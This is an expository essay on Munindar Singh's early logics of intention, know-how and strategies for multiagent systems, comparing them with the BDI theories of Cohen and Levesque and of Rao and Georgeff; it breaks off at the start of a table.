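# Munindar P. Singh's early logics of intention, know-how and communication

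## What was Singh trying to describe, and with what model of action and time?

Munindar P. Singh is a computer scientist who in the early 1990s built a logic for describing groups of interacting programs by what each one intends, what it knows how to do and what it tells the others. A logic here means a formal language with exact rules for when its sentences are true. If the rules cover a sentence like "the controller intends to keep the runway clear", an engineer can put it into a specification and prove things about any system that meets that specification. The main statement of the theory is a book from the field then called distributed artificial intelligence, the study of systems that contain several intelligent programs.

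In the preface to *Multiagent Systems*, Singh (1994) traces the book to a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin under Nicholas Asher and Allen Emerson. Emerson was an authority on temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually" that computer scientists use to check programs, and much of the book's machinery comes from that field. NC State University, Singh's later employer, dates the doctorate to 1993. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, supported Singh for much of this time, and from 1991 that support came through a project on databases of different kinds.

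The book addresses a practical problem close to that work. Large systems contain parts that different people built at different times and that their owners run as they see fit. Someone has to specify how the parts must behave toward one another, so that an owner can replace one without breaking the rest. Singh complained that research on this mostly covered data formats and message delivery, with little on what the messages mean. Designers therefore invented each pattern of interaction from scratch and left its meaning implicit in procedures, some of them network code, where it was hard to check or change.

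In an example from the opening chapter of *Multiagent Systems*, a pilot asks an air-traffic controller for permission to land. The controller knows of no free runway and asks a second controller, who answers that Runway B is free. The first controller offers it to the pilot, provided the pilot pays the charges, and the pilot agrees. The first controller then forbids the second to assign Runway B to any other plane. Each of the three may be a person or a program.

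Singh's requirements for correct behaviour at the airport include that controllers grant pilots' requests when possible, that they respect each other's prohibitions, and that a pilot who requests a runway intends to use it. These requirements don't specify how anyone's software works, so the airport can rewrite a controller's software without changing them. But nobody can check the requirements until words such as "intends" and "possible" are defined.

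### Describing a program from outside

McCarthy (1979) had already defended the use of mental words for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He allowed such ascriptions even for a thermostat, but thought them most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely. He argued that they can also help someone who has the complete program listing, because the program's current state may still be hard to observe, and a full simulation of the program and its surroundings could run a billion times too slowly.

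The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance, and treated it as the observer's choice. Allen Newell went further in *The Knowledge Level* (1981), arguing that the description picks out a real level of computer organisation, above the level of the program. Singh sets this difference aside and takes from all three the working definition that an agent is a system whose behaviour we can usefully describe by ascribing knowledge, intentions and the like to it. A cash machine qualifies, since people say that it "knows who I am" and "does not want to give me more money than my account balance".

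The cash machine also illustrates why ordinary temporal logic falls short. In *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, his 1995 restatement of the theory, Singh considers the rule that if a customer inserts a valid card and the machine has enough money, the machine pays out. This rule does not distinguish between whether the machine intends to pay and whether it can. A machine with jammed rollers intends to pay but cannot. A specification that separates intention from ability can require sensible behaviour in that case, such as offering a smaller sum when the machine cannot pay the full one.

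Singh reasons as a designer looking at the system from outside. An agent that had to prove theorems about its own situation would have to work from partial knowledge, drawing provisional conclusions and withdrawing them when new facts came in, and such reasoning is often computationally intractable. A designer can put the relevant conditions into the model first and then use ordinary deduction, even to prove facts about two processes that share storage and are unaware of each other. But the theory gives no method for building a good model, which Singh leaves to later work.

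Other researchers were formalising agents in similar terms, and much of their work drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman. He argued that an intention is a commitment, not a belief or an especially strong desire. Someone who intends to fly to Boston stops weighing whether to go and starts working out how. A BDI logic describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1995) characterise as a system's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The two formal theories of the day were Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's (1990) and Rao and Georgeff's (1991). Singh disagreed with both about what follows from having an intention.

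### Moments and scenarios

Singh's model adapts an older idea about the words "necessarily" and "possibly". A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and each world is assigned a set of alternative worlds. A statement is necessary at a world if it holds in every alternative to that world, and possible if it holds in at least one. Knowledge of facts, or know-that, works the same way, with the alternatives being the situations that an agent cannot rule out. The agent knows that Runway B is free if it is free in all of them. Before asking, the first controller cannot rule out that B is occupied, and so does not know that it is free.

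A familiar defect of this treatment is that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, however long the proof, because if q follows from p, then q holds in every situation where p does. No program or pilot reasons that well. In *Know-How*, a later survey chapter, Singh answers that when a designer ascribes the knowledge, the reasoning power in question is the designer's. The theory then describes what follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. That seems fine for proving a design correct, but much less so for predicting what a slow program will do in the next second.

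In Singh's model the worlds are moments. A moment is a point in time with a definite state, which consists of the basic facts that hold there. Each moment has a single past, but time can branch into different futures after it. A scenario at a moment consists of that moment and everything that follows it along one branch.

The first figure in the book's second chapter, *Technical Framework*, shows two agents acting at the same time from a moment t0. The first agent can do action a or action b. If it does a, the world moves to t1 or t2, and if it does b, the world moves to t3 or t4. In each case, the second agent's action determines which. The first agent can therefore choose between the pair t1, t2 and the pair t3, t4, but it cannot choose between the moments within a pair. Singh calls actions "package deals", meaning that an agent takes an action with its whole range of outcomes or not at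 all.

The 1995 restatement uses the same figure to describe a household robot. Action a is turning on high heat and b is turning on medium heat, while the other agent may open a window or turn on a light. High heat warms the room whatever the other agent does, but medium heat warms it quickly only if the window stays shut.

James Allen and Yoav Shoham, who had built influential theories of time for artificial intelligence, kept time linear because they thought branches merely reflect ignorance of the future, which a theory can represent in other ways. Singh replied that the branches represent choice, since a controller who knew every fact about the present would still have two runways to pick from. He represented what an agent does not know with a set of alternative moments, and this ignorance can concern the past as easily as the future. Rao and Georgeff make the same distinction in *Modeling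 Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, using several possible worlds for what the agent does not know and branches inside each world for what it can choose.

In *Toward a Model Theory of Actions*, Singh grants that in a perfectly deterministic universe the branches would represent the modeller's ignorance, though not the agent's. This complicates his reply a little, but I think his argument still holds, since a specification has to cover options that an agent might have taken. The concession does make branching a feature of useful descriptions more than of the world.

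### What will happen, and what could

Singh uses "real scenario" for the one scenario at a moment that will in fact happen. Every moment has a real scenario, including moments that the world never reaches, so a designer can ask what would have followed if the pilot had turned away. To keep this coherent, the model requires that at any later moment on a real scenario, the real scenario is the rest of the same branch.

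The formal language has a symbol for each way of looking ahead. In the table, p is any condition, x is an agent, and a is an action.

| Formula | Reading | When it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fp | eventually p | on a given scenario, p holds now or at some later moment |
| A | on all scenarios | what follows holds on every scenario at this moment |
| E | on some scenario | what follows holds on at least one of them |
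| R | on the real scenario | what follows holds on the one that will happen |
| x⟨a⟩p | x does a, with p | on a given scenario, x does a and p holds at some point during it |
| x[a]p | if x does a, then p | on a given scenario, either x does not do a, or p holds at some point during it |

AFp means that p is inevitable, EFp that p could come about, and RFp that p will come about. If p is inevitable then it will happen, and if it will happen then it could, but neither implication holds in reverse. "Eventually" includes the present, so a condition that already holds also counts as eventually holding.

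The action symbols can be combined with the others. For the robot, A x[a]warm is true at t0, since the room gets warm on every scenario where the robot turns on high heat. But the formula is also true of any action the robot cannot perform, because there are then no scenarios to check. A designer therefore has to add E x⟨a⟩true, which means that the robot does a on at least one scenario. Together, the two formulas describe an action that is available and sure to work, and Singh's definition of know-how builds on that pattern.

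The phrase "at some point during it" is needed because actions take time, and how long they take varies. Earlier theories, including Cohen and Levesque's, usually had one agent acting at a time, in steps of equal length. In Singh's model, one agent may be moving a block while another turns a knob, and either may finish first, depending on the scenario. If the language could describe only the end of an action, an agent that hopped north from just below the equator would count as crossing it without ever being at it.

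To limit this freedom, Singh requires that time never end, that every agent always be doing something (waiting counts as an action), and that an agent reach or pass any later moment on a scenario after finitely many of its actions. Without the last requirement, a condition could be inevitable even though no finite series of choices would reach it.

The most important constraint is weak determinism. If the same basic facts hold at two moments, the same courses of events are possible from both. Intentions and beliefs are not among those facts, so two moments can be physically identical and have different real scenarios because the agents intend different things. Singh rejects as unhelpful the view that a program's intentions belong to the physical state because they are stored in its memory. On that view, any action that an agent was not going to choose would count as physically impossible,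 leaving no choices to describe.

This generality made the formalism more complex. In both *Know-How* and the 1995 restatement, Singh goes back to discrete time and actions of one unit each, which makes the definitions much shorter. An online survey of agent theories from November 1994, in its entry headed *Singh* (1994), describes the formalism as "extremely rich" and too complex to discuss there in detail.

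### Strategies

Basic actions are too fine a grain for most specifications. Nobody can plan in advance each step of a robot's walk down a hall where people and furniture move about. Singh therefore adds strategies, abstract programs that state what an agent is to bring about and leave the steps open. There are five forms:

- skip, which does nothing;
- do(q), which brings about the condition q by whatever basic actions serve;
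- Y1; Y2, which carries out one strategy and then another;
- if q then Y1 else Y2;
- while q do Y1.

One of the book's examples is a household agent that fetches the newspaper. On a winter morning its strategy might be:

do(at the door); while snow on the steps do (do(shovel full); do(shovel empty)); do(holding the paper)

One function gives the part of a strategy that is due at a given moment, and another gives the part that would remain after it. If L stands for the whole "while" loop, the strategy unfolds like this.

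| Situation | Due now | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the kitchen | do(at the door) | L; do(holding the paper) |
| At the door, snow on the steps, shovel empty | do(shovel full) | do(shovel empty); L; do(holding the paper) |
| Shovel full | do(shovel empty) | L; do(holding the paper) |
| Shovel empty, steps clear | do(holding the paper) | skip |

The agent tests for snow before each pass through the loop. If q already holds, do(q) reduces to skip, so an agent that starts at the door goes straight to shovelling.

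A strategy does not give an agent new abilities, and the agent need not store it as a plan. It can be the designer's summary of how hardware behaves. The notation works well for conditions that an agent brings about, but poorly for open-ended activities such as taking a walk. Singh thought this limitation was harmless because he believed specifications of artificial systems do not call for such activities. Air traffic control seems to be a counterexample, because a controller has to keep planes apart the whole time. In *Know-How*, Singh agrees that maintaining a condition is as natural an aim as achieving one.

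The model assigns every agent, at every moment, the strategy that it is then following or trying to follow. The agent may not succeed. The robot, for example, may shovel all morning and still not clear the snow because more keeps falling.

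## What does it mean to intend something in this theory, and how does that differ from BDI logics?

In *Intentions*, the third chapter of his book, Singh defines an agent's intentions as whatever comes about on every scenario on which it carries out its current strategy. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent will succeed, so a robot that shovels all morning without clearing the steps still intends to clear them.

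Write xIp for "x intends p". At a given moment, xIp is true if x is then following some strategy Y for which this formula holds:

A(x⟨Y⟩true → Fp)

An agent x with strategy Y intends p if p holds now or later in every scenario where x carries out Y. The robot's strategy was to clear the steps and then fetch the newspaper. In every scenario where it finishes, the steps are clear at some point and it ends up holding the paper, so it intends both. Scenarios where snow keeps falling don't count, because the robot never finishes in them.

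Singh uses the example of a photocopier to explain why he restricts intentions to these necessary consequences. An agent whose strategy is to load paper has to pick up a ream, but any ream would work equally well. The agent therefore intends to load paper but doesn't intend to pick up the particular ream it takes, even though it picks up that ream deliberately. Singh follows Bratman in separating what an agent intends from what it does intentionally, and holds that only the former can explain its actions.

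A more common approach would give each agent a set of preferred scenarios and say that it intends whatever those scenarios have in common. Singh starts from this idea but uses strategies to determine the preferences, because he wants them to come from something a designer can find in the system. He also considers the objection that programs merely reflect their designers' intentions. Some systems, such as markets, have no single designer. When there is one, the designer sets general policy ("ask for help under heavy load"), while the agent intends something specific, such as asking its nearest neighbour now. And if only the designer's intent mattered, no system would ever perform incorrectly.

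An agent carries out the strategy do(q) when q first comes to hold, and carries out a loop when its test first fails, after finitely many passes. The agent need not be the cause. If a neighbour hands the robot its newspaper, the robot has carried out do(holding the paper). Singh considers this an advantage because the agent can benefit from luck without revising its strategy. The definition also implies, though Singh doesn't state it, that an agent whose whole strategy is do(q) intends p exactly when p occurs on every scenario where q occurs.

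### What holds outright, and what needs a further condition

The properties Singh discusses require two more symbols. G means "from now on, always", and xBp means that x believes p, i.e. that p holds in every alternative x considers possible.

| Property | Formula | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint consistency | if xIp and xIq, then xI(Fp and Fq) | holds outright |
| Persistence does not guarantee success | EG(xIp and not p) can be true | holds outright |
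| Satisfiability | if xIp, then EFp | needs every strategy to be one that its agent carries out on some scenario |
| No belief in failure | xIp and xB(not RFp) are never both true | needs x to consider at least one alternative where p will happen |
| No required belief in success | xIp can be true while xB(RFp) is false | the definition allows it |
| Belief that success is possible | if xIp, then xB(EFp) | needs p to be possible in every alternative that x considers |

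Joint consistency holds because an agent has exactly one strategy at a time. It doesn't require the agent to intend that both conditions hold at the same moment. The robot intends to be at the door and to hold the paper, but perhaps at different moments. The property doesn't extend across agents, so two opponents in a game can each intend to win.

Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that an agent can sensibly intend something without believing it will succeed, but not while believing it will fail. For example, a controller can sensibly intend to land a plane on Runway B while doubting that it will work, but not while convinced that it won't. The formulas use R because these beliefs are about what will happen. An agent that believes only that failure is possible can still sensibly have the intention.

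The condition for satisfiability matters more than it seems to. Singh points out that an agent with the strategy do(false), which nobody can carry out, intends the impossible. By the definition, this agent intends everything, including both p and its negation, because there are no scenarios to check.

The same problem arises with sensible strategies. Singh notes that no agent finishes a loop of the form "while true do Y". A controller whose strategy is to keep separating planes forever would therefore intend that they collide. The condition in the table avoids this absurd result by excluding such strategies.

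A second consequence holds even when every strategy is achievable. If p is inevitable, it occurs on all scenarios, including those where the agent carries out its strategy, so any agent with a strategy intends tomorrow's sunrise. Since "eventually" includes the present, the agent also intends whatever is already true. A designer who knows that an agent intends p therefore can't conclude that the agent is doing anything about p. The designer could exclude these cases by requiring p to be avoidable, but Singh's definition doesn't require this.

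Singh rejects a condition that would allow an agent only those actions that might advance its strategy. The condition is motivated by Bratman's view that intentions limit an agent's choices, and it would tie intention more closely to action. But it would change what the agent can do, when the aim was to describe what the agent will do. A pilot who decided to land would at once lose the ability to stay in the air. The condition would also violate weak determinism, under which physically identical moments offer the same possible futures.

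### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque had built their definition from belief, goals and persistence over time. In their theory each possible world is a single line of events, with no branches. An agent has a persistent goal that p if three things are true:

- it believes that p is now false;
- it has the goal that p become true later;
- it will not give up that goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

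To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of doing it immediately after believing that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes lucky accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to kill his uncle becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man has not done what he intended. For intentions to bring about a state of affairs, the definition adds a belief that some course of events will lead to that state, and requires that the course that actually occurs be compatible with the agent's goals.

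The rule for giving up goals is central to Cohen and Levesque's theory. In the abstract of *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), they say it lets them capture several important properties of intention. Singh thought the rule didn't belong in a definition of intention. According to *Intentions*, including it confuses what an intention is with a policy for revising intentions. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, someone who drops a plan for a reason the definition doesn't list never had the intention, because the persistence clause was false from the start.

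In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh 1991), Joe intends to go to Mars to get into the history books, but gives up when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars, and he doesn't believe that going is impossible. Cohen and Levesque have a version in which an agent may also drop an intention when its reason for it lapses, but Joe still wants to get into the history books.

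One could loosen the rule so that agents drop intentions that require too much to carry out. Singh argues that the rule then becomes "intend something as long as it is useful to do so", which is a tautology for a rational agent. An agent that follows it must also keep asking whether each intention is still useful, so it loses the benefit of having intentions, which was that an agent with little time to think could settle a question and move on. This objection seems right about an agent that applies the loosened rule at every step. It is less clearly a problem for the original rule, which an agent can follow just by noticing success or impossibility.

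Singh instead treats commitment as an amount. When an agent deliberates and adopts an intention, it sets its commitment equal to the utility it expects from success. Each action it takes for the intention reduces that commitment by the action's cost. Once every action that would serve the intention costs more than what remains, the agent must eventually deliberate again, and may then drop the intention or renew it. Suppose a traveller commits 50 units to reaching the airport and spends 10 hailing taxis that don't stop. The remaining 40 are enough to rent a car at 30, but not to hijack a bus, Singh's example of over-commitment, which would realistically cost more than 40.

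The book leaves this account out. Singh says there that he doesn't believe any purely qualitative rule can settle how long an agent should persist. He offers designers only an optional constraint, under which an agent keeps its strategy as long as it makes proper progress.

### The counterexamples and a later repair

Singh's other complaint was technical. Cohen and Levesque describe certain properties of their theory as "easy to see", but he constructed counterexamples to them within the theory itself. He set these out in a 1992 paper, which Creel quotes and reconstructs in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), a master's thesis at Texas A&M University.

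One counterexample is to the claim that an agent who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. Suppose the agent has just done a, as it expected to, and knows this. It can still have a persistent goal of doing the whole sequence, which it has not yet done. But a persistent goal must be for something the agent believes is not yet the case, so it can't have a persistent goal of having done a. It therefore doesn't intend a, even though it intends a followed by b. Creel gives the example of a farmer who grew alfalfa last season and now plans to grow alfalfa again, then beans. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, the farmer intends to grow alfalfa and then beans but doesn't intend to grow alfalfa.

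Another example involves a cafeteria worker with one order for tea and one for coffee. The worker picks up a cup before deciding which to pour, perhaps because it depends on which pot is ready. Cohen and Levesque require an agent to believe beforehand that it is about to do the entire action. The worker has no such belief about either drink, so by their definition serving one doesn't fulfil the intention to serve it. Singh's remaining objection was to a theorem under which persistence leads to success too easily.

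In 2007 Creel, Menzel and Ioerger presented a repaired theory in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a short paper with the same title as the thesis. To their knowledge, nobody had yet explicitly solved the problems Singh raised within Cohen and Levesque's framework. They distinguish weak from strong intention. A weak intention is a persistent goal of personally bringing something about, with or without a complete plan. A strong intention adds the belief that one is now about to do it by a definite course of action. The cafeteria worker can weakly intend both drinks and form a strong intention once the choice of pot is clear.

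Repetition is harder to fix. Creel and colleagues require that an agent intend each action for the sake of some outcome, and that repeated actions have different outcomes. For example, a lumberjack wants a deeper cut with every stroke, and someone who rings an alarm twice wants the second ring to warn whoever is in earshot then. This works for most plans, but not for an agent that simply wants the same result twice in a row. The thesis sets that case aside on the grounds that it arises only for agents that react without planning.

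The repair handles the counterexamples better than it handles Singh's main objection. Both kinds of intention still contain a persistent goal, so the rule for giving up that goal remains part of what "intend" means. Chisholm's driver also raises a new problem, because he now fulfils his weak intention by accident. And an agent with a strong intention believes that it will succeed, though under the asymmetry thesis an intention should not require that belief.

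### Separate relations for belief, goal and intention

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as primitive, along with belief and goals. They use three relations, which pick out the worlds an agent believes possible, those that fit its goals, and those it has committed itself to trying to realise. Each world is a branching tree. An agent intends p if p holds in all its intention worlds, and similarly for beliefs and goals. Every belief world must contain a goal world, formed by removing some of its branches, and every goal world must contain an intention world in the same way. Removing branches represents choosing among the options.

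Policies for giving up intentions then become separate axioms, which a designer can swap without changing what "intend" means. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent also gives up when success is no longer among its goals. This separation meets Singh's earlier objection to Cohen and Levesque.

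Singh praised Rao and Georgeff's theory for satisfying the asymmetry thesis and for not forcing agents to intend everything they believe will follow from their intentions. But he read them as identifying goals with desires, and objected that their rules make an agent's goals consistent. People's desires often conflict, and people can be rational without making them consistent. Singh left desires out of his own theory partly because one can infer little about how an agent will act from desires it can't jointly satisfy.

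The criticism is only partly fair. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff say that desires can conflict and define goals as consistent desires that the agent has chosen. But they also describe the goal relation as picking out situations that the agent desires to be in, so the confusion is understandable. Singh had a further objection that applies whichever label is used. If goals are an agent's ends and intentions its means, then a plan with several levels, where each means is also an end for the level below, would seem to need a new concept for every level. He also thought that theories with primitive relations left it unclear what a designer should build to make the relations true. Despite the disagreement, the three later wrote a textbook chapter together.

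### Does the bomber intend to destroy the school?

Bratman describes a bomber who intends to bomb a munitions plant and believes that this will blow up the school next door. Most people would say that he foresees the school's destruction but doesn't intend it. That distinction is hard to preserve in a logic, a difficulty Rao and Georgeff named the side-effect problem.

Singh claims that his theory avoids it, because all three of these statements can be true together:

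- xIp (the bomber intends to bomb the plant);
- xB AG(p → q) (he believes that whenever the plant is bombed, the school blows up);
- not xIq (he doesn't intend that the school blow up).

This is correct but much weaker than it appears, because the three statements can be true together only where the bomber's belief is false. If the belief is true, every scenario in which he carries out his strategy includes a moment when the plant is bombed and the school blows up. By Singh's definition, he then intends the school's destruction.

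Beliefs play no part in the result. A bomber who had never heard of the school would still intend its destruction. But a single scenario in which the bombs hit the plant and the school survives would remove the intention, however improbable that scenario was. Whether the bomber intends the destruction therefore depends on which remote possibilities the designer included in the model.

Rao and Georgeff also handle the case where the belief is true. In their example, a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this is always painful. Her intention worlds may include one where the filling is painless, even though she believes no such world is possible. She intends only what holds in all her intention worlds, so she doesn't intend the pain. This is the formal result people want, but it oddly implies that she has committed herself to trying to realise a world she believes can't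 exist.

Singh directly defends a related feature of his theory, that agents intend every logical consequence of what they intend. He grants that people don't. Someone may intend to have an operation without intending to spend a day in hospital, even if the first entails the second. But if q follows logically from p, no possible action brings about p without q. An observer who judges agents from outside, by what their actions could achieve, therefore has no principled reason to ascribe one intention and deny the other. The same reasoning applies to the bomber whenever nothing he could do would destroy the plant and spare the school.

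This has some appeal for specifying software. Singh suggests that a designer may require an agent to have worked out its priorities and then hold it responsible for whatever it does. For example, a controller would be responsible for a collision it caused only as a side effect. He still calls the feature a shortcoming for anyone trying to clarify the concept of intention. Robert Boyer, a specialist in automated proof, advised checking every proof in such a theory for steps that misuse this inference. Singh admits that users therefore can't simply rely on its theorems the way they could in ordinary mathematics.

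Rao and Georgeff's agents also intend all logical truths and everything that follows from their intentions. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993), Konolige and Pollack responded to difficulties with this family of logics by representing the agent's cognitive state directly, which they argued gave a much simpler model. Singh and Nicholas Asher had taken a similar approach in *A logic of intentions and beliefs* (1993). Their logic builds on discourse representation theory, a linguistic account of the information people convey in connected speech. In their logic, an agent can intend one condition without intending a logically equivalent one, because the agent may represent the two differently.

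Outside readers at first knew Singh's work partly through this second logic. In *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, Wooldridge (1992) finds Singh's motivation similar to his own but the techniques "quite different", and the only account of intention he describes from Singh is the one based on discourse representation. He comments on the idea of basing intentions on strategies when discussing Eric Werner's work rather than Singh's, and it seems to him more flexible there than Cohen and Levesque's treatment of goals.

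Singh considered the logic he built with Asher more accurate about minds but less useful for his purpose. To apply it, a designer must know how an agent represents its intentions, but that information is usually missing in a system like the airport.

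## What is know-how, and when does an agent that intends something succeed?

A robot that intends to clear the steps may not know how to do it. In the fourth chapter of his book, Singh argues that know-how needs its own theory, whereas most formal work on action at the time treated it as knowing the right facts. Suppose an agent stands in the rain with a closed umbrella. It may not know how to open the umbrella, but an observer who considers only beliefs and intentions has to conclude that the agent doesn't believe it is raining or that it intends to get wet.

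The distinction between knowing how and knowing that comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle opposed the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, his best-known objection is that consulting a rule is also something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thinking, nobody could ever begin. Carl Ginet replied that people use knowledge without contemplating it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically. Singh found support in Ryle for the idea that much intelligent action is unplanned reaction, but no help in formalising it.

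Earlier formal theories of know-how were based on plans. In Robert Moore's account, as Singh describes it, an agent knows how to achieve p by a plan if it knows that the plan achieves p and can identify every action in it. Leora Morgenstern extended this to plans that include asking others for information. Both accounts specify what an agent must know to execute a given plan, but they don't cover an agent that has no such plan and chooses each action as events unfold.

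### Ability

Singh first defines ability, which doesn't depend on what the agent knows. His definition uses trees of actions. Each tree has a first action and a set of smaller trees, and the agent picks one of these when the first action ends. For example, a sailor might head straight for the equator and then set the sails according to the wind there. The tree only describes the choices the agent could make, so the agent need not store it. Every tree is finite, so the agent must reach its aim in a limited number of steps.

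An agent is able to achieve p if some tree lets it force p to occur. In the book's example, an agent at moment t0 can do action a or action b, and p never occurs if it does b. If it does a, the result depends on what a second agent does at the same time. The world moves either to t2, where p holds, or to t1, where p is still false but doing a again makes p certain. The first agent can't choose between t1 and t2, but it is able to achieve p because it can do a again if it reaches t1.

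Write able(p) for "the agent is able to achieve p". Singh gives two axioms:

- p → able(p)
- (E⟨a⟩true and A[a]able(p)) → able(p), for any action a

By the first axiom, an agent is able to achieve a condition that already holds. By the second, it is able to achieve a condition if some available action always leads to a moment at which it has that ability. In the example, the agent is able at t2 to achieve p by the first axiom, and at t1 by the second. Since a leads from t0 only to those two moments, the agent is also able at t0 to achieve p, again by the second axiom.

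Singh presents these axioms as complete, meaning that together with the underlying logic they prove every truth about ability. They seem too weak for that, because they only establish that agents have abilities, never that they lack them. Both axioms would still hold if every agent could do everything. Proving that no agent can make a contradiction true also requires assuming that agents have only the abilities the axioms generate, which follows from the definition by finite trees but not from the axioms.

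A stranger consequence is that if p is inevitable, every agent is able to achieve it, because p will occur whatever the agent does. For example, if Halley's comet must return, every agent is able to bring it back.

Singh therefore also defines proper ability, which excludes anything inevitable or already true. This definition is closer to ordinary speech but harder to reason with. An agent may be properly able to achieve p but not something that follows from p, because the consequence may be inevitable. And an agent that is properly able to become properly able to achieve p is not properly able to achieve p now, because proper ability excludes what is already true.

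For most specifications, Singh prefers the broader notion. A household robot should know how to get upstairs when someone calls, and there is no harm in counting a robot that is already upstairs. In his later survey, Singh discusses a rival theory that excludes inevitable outcomes. He suggests that this restriction is about conversation, since saying that someone can bring about the inevitable would be odd even if it were true.

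### Adding knowledge

An agent that can dial every combination of a safe is able to open it, because the right combination is among them. Singh holds that it doesn't know how to open the safe unless it also knows which combination to dial. With knows(p) for know-that and knowshow(p) for know-how, the axioms become:

- knows(p) → knowshow(p)
- knows(E⟨a⟩true and A[a]knowshow(p)) → knowshow(p), for any action a

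Because of where "knows" appears in the second axiom, there must be a particular action that the agent knows will work. It isn't enough for the agent to know that some action or other will.

Suppose a safe has 1,000 possible codes and locks permanently after three wrong tries. An agent with no information about the code is able to open the safe, because it can dial the right code and doing so is sure to work. The agent even knows that it is able to. But it can try only three codes, and the right one could be any of the other 997, so it doesn't know how to open the safe. If a note narrowed the code to three possibilities, the agent would know how.

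If a wrong try doesn't lock the safe, an agent with no information knows how to open it, because it can dial 000, 001 and so on until the door opens. The book doesn't mention a lockout, so by its own definition Singh's agent may know how to open the safe after all. The survey fixes the example by assuming that one wrong try rules out later success. The definition still counts a search through a billion codes as know-how, and Singh lists time limits among the problems that need more work.

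The agent must also be able to recognise success. If the safe opened silently, an agent that couldn't tell it was open might keep dialling and lock it again.

Singh's theory of know-how began with Ryle, but it relies heavily on know-that. His definition comes close to a simple version of the view Ryle opposed, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as the view that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way, that it is a way to do it. In the survey, Singh accepts that know-how for complex actions includes know-that, and says he doesn't support all of the philosophical positions associated with the distinction between the two. His case for treating know-how separately is better understood as a case for giving it its own rules.

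The definition also leaves out how an agent acquires a skill. In the encyclopedia's example, a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but still can't swim. Singh's theory takes basic actions as given, so it can describe how an agent chooses among strokes it has already mastered, but not how it learns them.

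Know-how in this theory also depends on the present situation. A pianist locked in an empty cell doesn't know how to play a sonata, because no available action would produce one. In the survey, Singh explains that separating ability from opportunity would require imagining situations where the agent has the opportunity, while making sure that the opportunity doesn't itself create or destroy the ability. As an alternative, he offers "reliable know-how", which an agent has if it has know-how at every possible moment. That seems too strong, because the pianist would lack reliable know-how if being locked in the cell were merely possible. Singh notes that one could count only relevant moments, but this would make the definition more complex.

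### Know-how through strategies

Designers usually describe agents by strategies, so Singh also defines know-how relative to a strategy Y. An agent knows how to achieve p by following Y if three things are true:

- it knows which part of Y is due now;
- it knows how to carry out that part;
- it knows that, whenever it finishes that part, it will know how to achieve p by following the rest.

In the kitchen, the robot that fetches the newspaper needs to know that it will be able to tell whether there is snow on the steps when it reaches the door. It doesn't need to know yet whether there is any, but it can't follow an instruction that begins "while snow on the steps" without knowing whether the test holds. If snow might fall faster than the robot can shovel, the robot doesn't know how to carry out the strategy, because there is a scenario where the loop never ends.

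Singh proves that an agent has know-how by some strategy exactly when it has know-how by some tree, so strategies give agents no extra know-how.

Neither version covers a controller that has to keep planes apart all day, so the survey adds knowing how to maintain a condition. The agent must know that the condition holds now, and must have an action after which, whatever other agents do, it will still know how to maintain the condition. Unlike knowing how to achieve something, this kind of know-how never reaches a last step. Singh says that nobody had yet thoroughly studied how it relates to intentions.

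### The success theorem

The book's fifth chapter, *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, starts from the intuition that an agent will bring about whatever it both intends and knows how to achieve. The theorem that Singh proves is slightly different:

If x has strategy Y, and A(x⟨Y⟩true → Fp), and x knows how to carry out Y, then RFp.

The first two conditions define intending p. The conclusion is that p will really happen. The theorem also relies on two rules about how agents behave.

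The first is Singh's optional constraint that an agent keeps its strategy while it is making proper progress, so once it finishes the part of the strategy that is due, it moves on to the rest.

Under the second rule, if an agent's strategy selects any actions, the agent does one of them. A strategy selects an action if the agent knows that the action is available and that, whatever the outcome, the agent will either have completed the part of the strategy that is due or know how to complete it. Unlike the limit on available actions that Singh rejected, this rule applies only to the real scenario, so the agent could still have done something else. If the strategy selects no action, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent may gamble or do nothing.

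The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the due part is do(q) and q is false. Since the agent knows how to achieve q, its strategy selects at least one action, and the agent does one of those selected.
2. Afterwards the agent has achieved q or still knows how to. If it hasn't achieved q, the first step applies again. Trees are finite, so q eventually comes about.
3. The agent moves on to the rest of Y, which it also knows how to carry out. It has finitely many parts to complete, so it completes Y on the real scenario.
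4. Since p occurs on every scenario where the agent carries out Y, it occurs on the real one.

The second step has a gap. A man on a riverbank might intend to swim across and be able to do so at any time. Waiting a minute is also a selected action, because he will still know how to cross afterward. Each tree is finite, but he can start a new one every minute, so he can wait forever without breaking either rule.

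Singh comes close to this problem when he discusses Buridan's donkey, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good bales of hay. He says that his rule makes the donkey choose, assuming that its strategy selects only steps towards a bale. In general, the strategy may also select waiting. One repair would be to make agents choose an action that begins one of the shortest available trees. Each action would then reduce the number of steps the agent might still need, and the proof would work.

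Singh uses a river to show why an agent needs both know-how and action. The same example extends to the other conditions.

| What is missing | What happens at the river |
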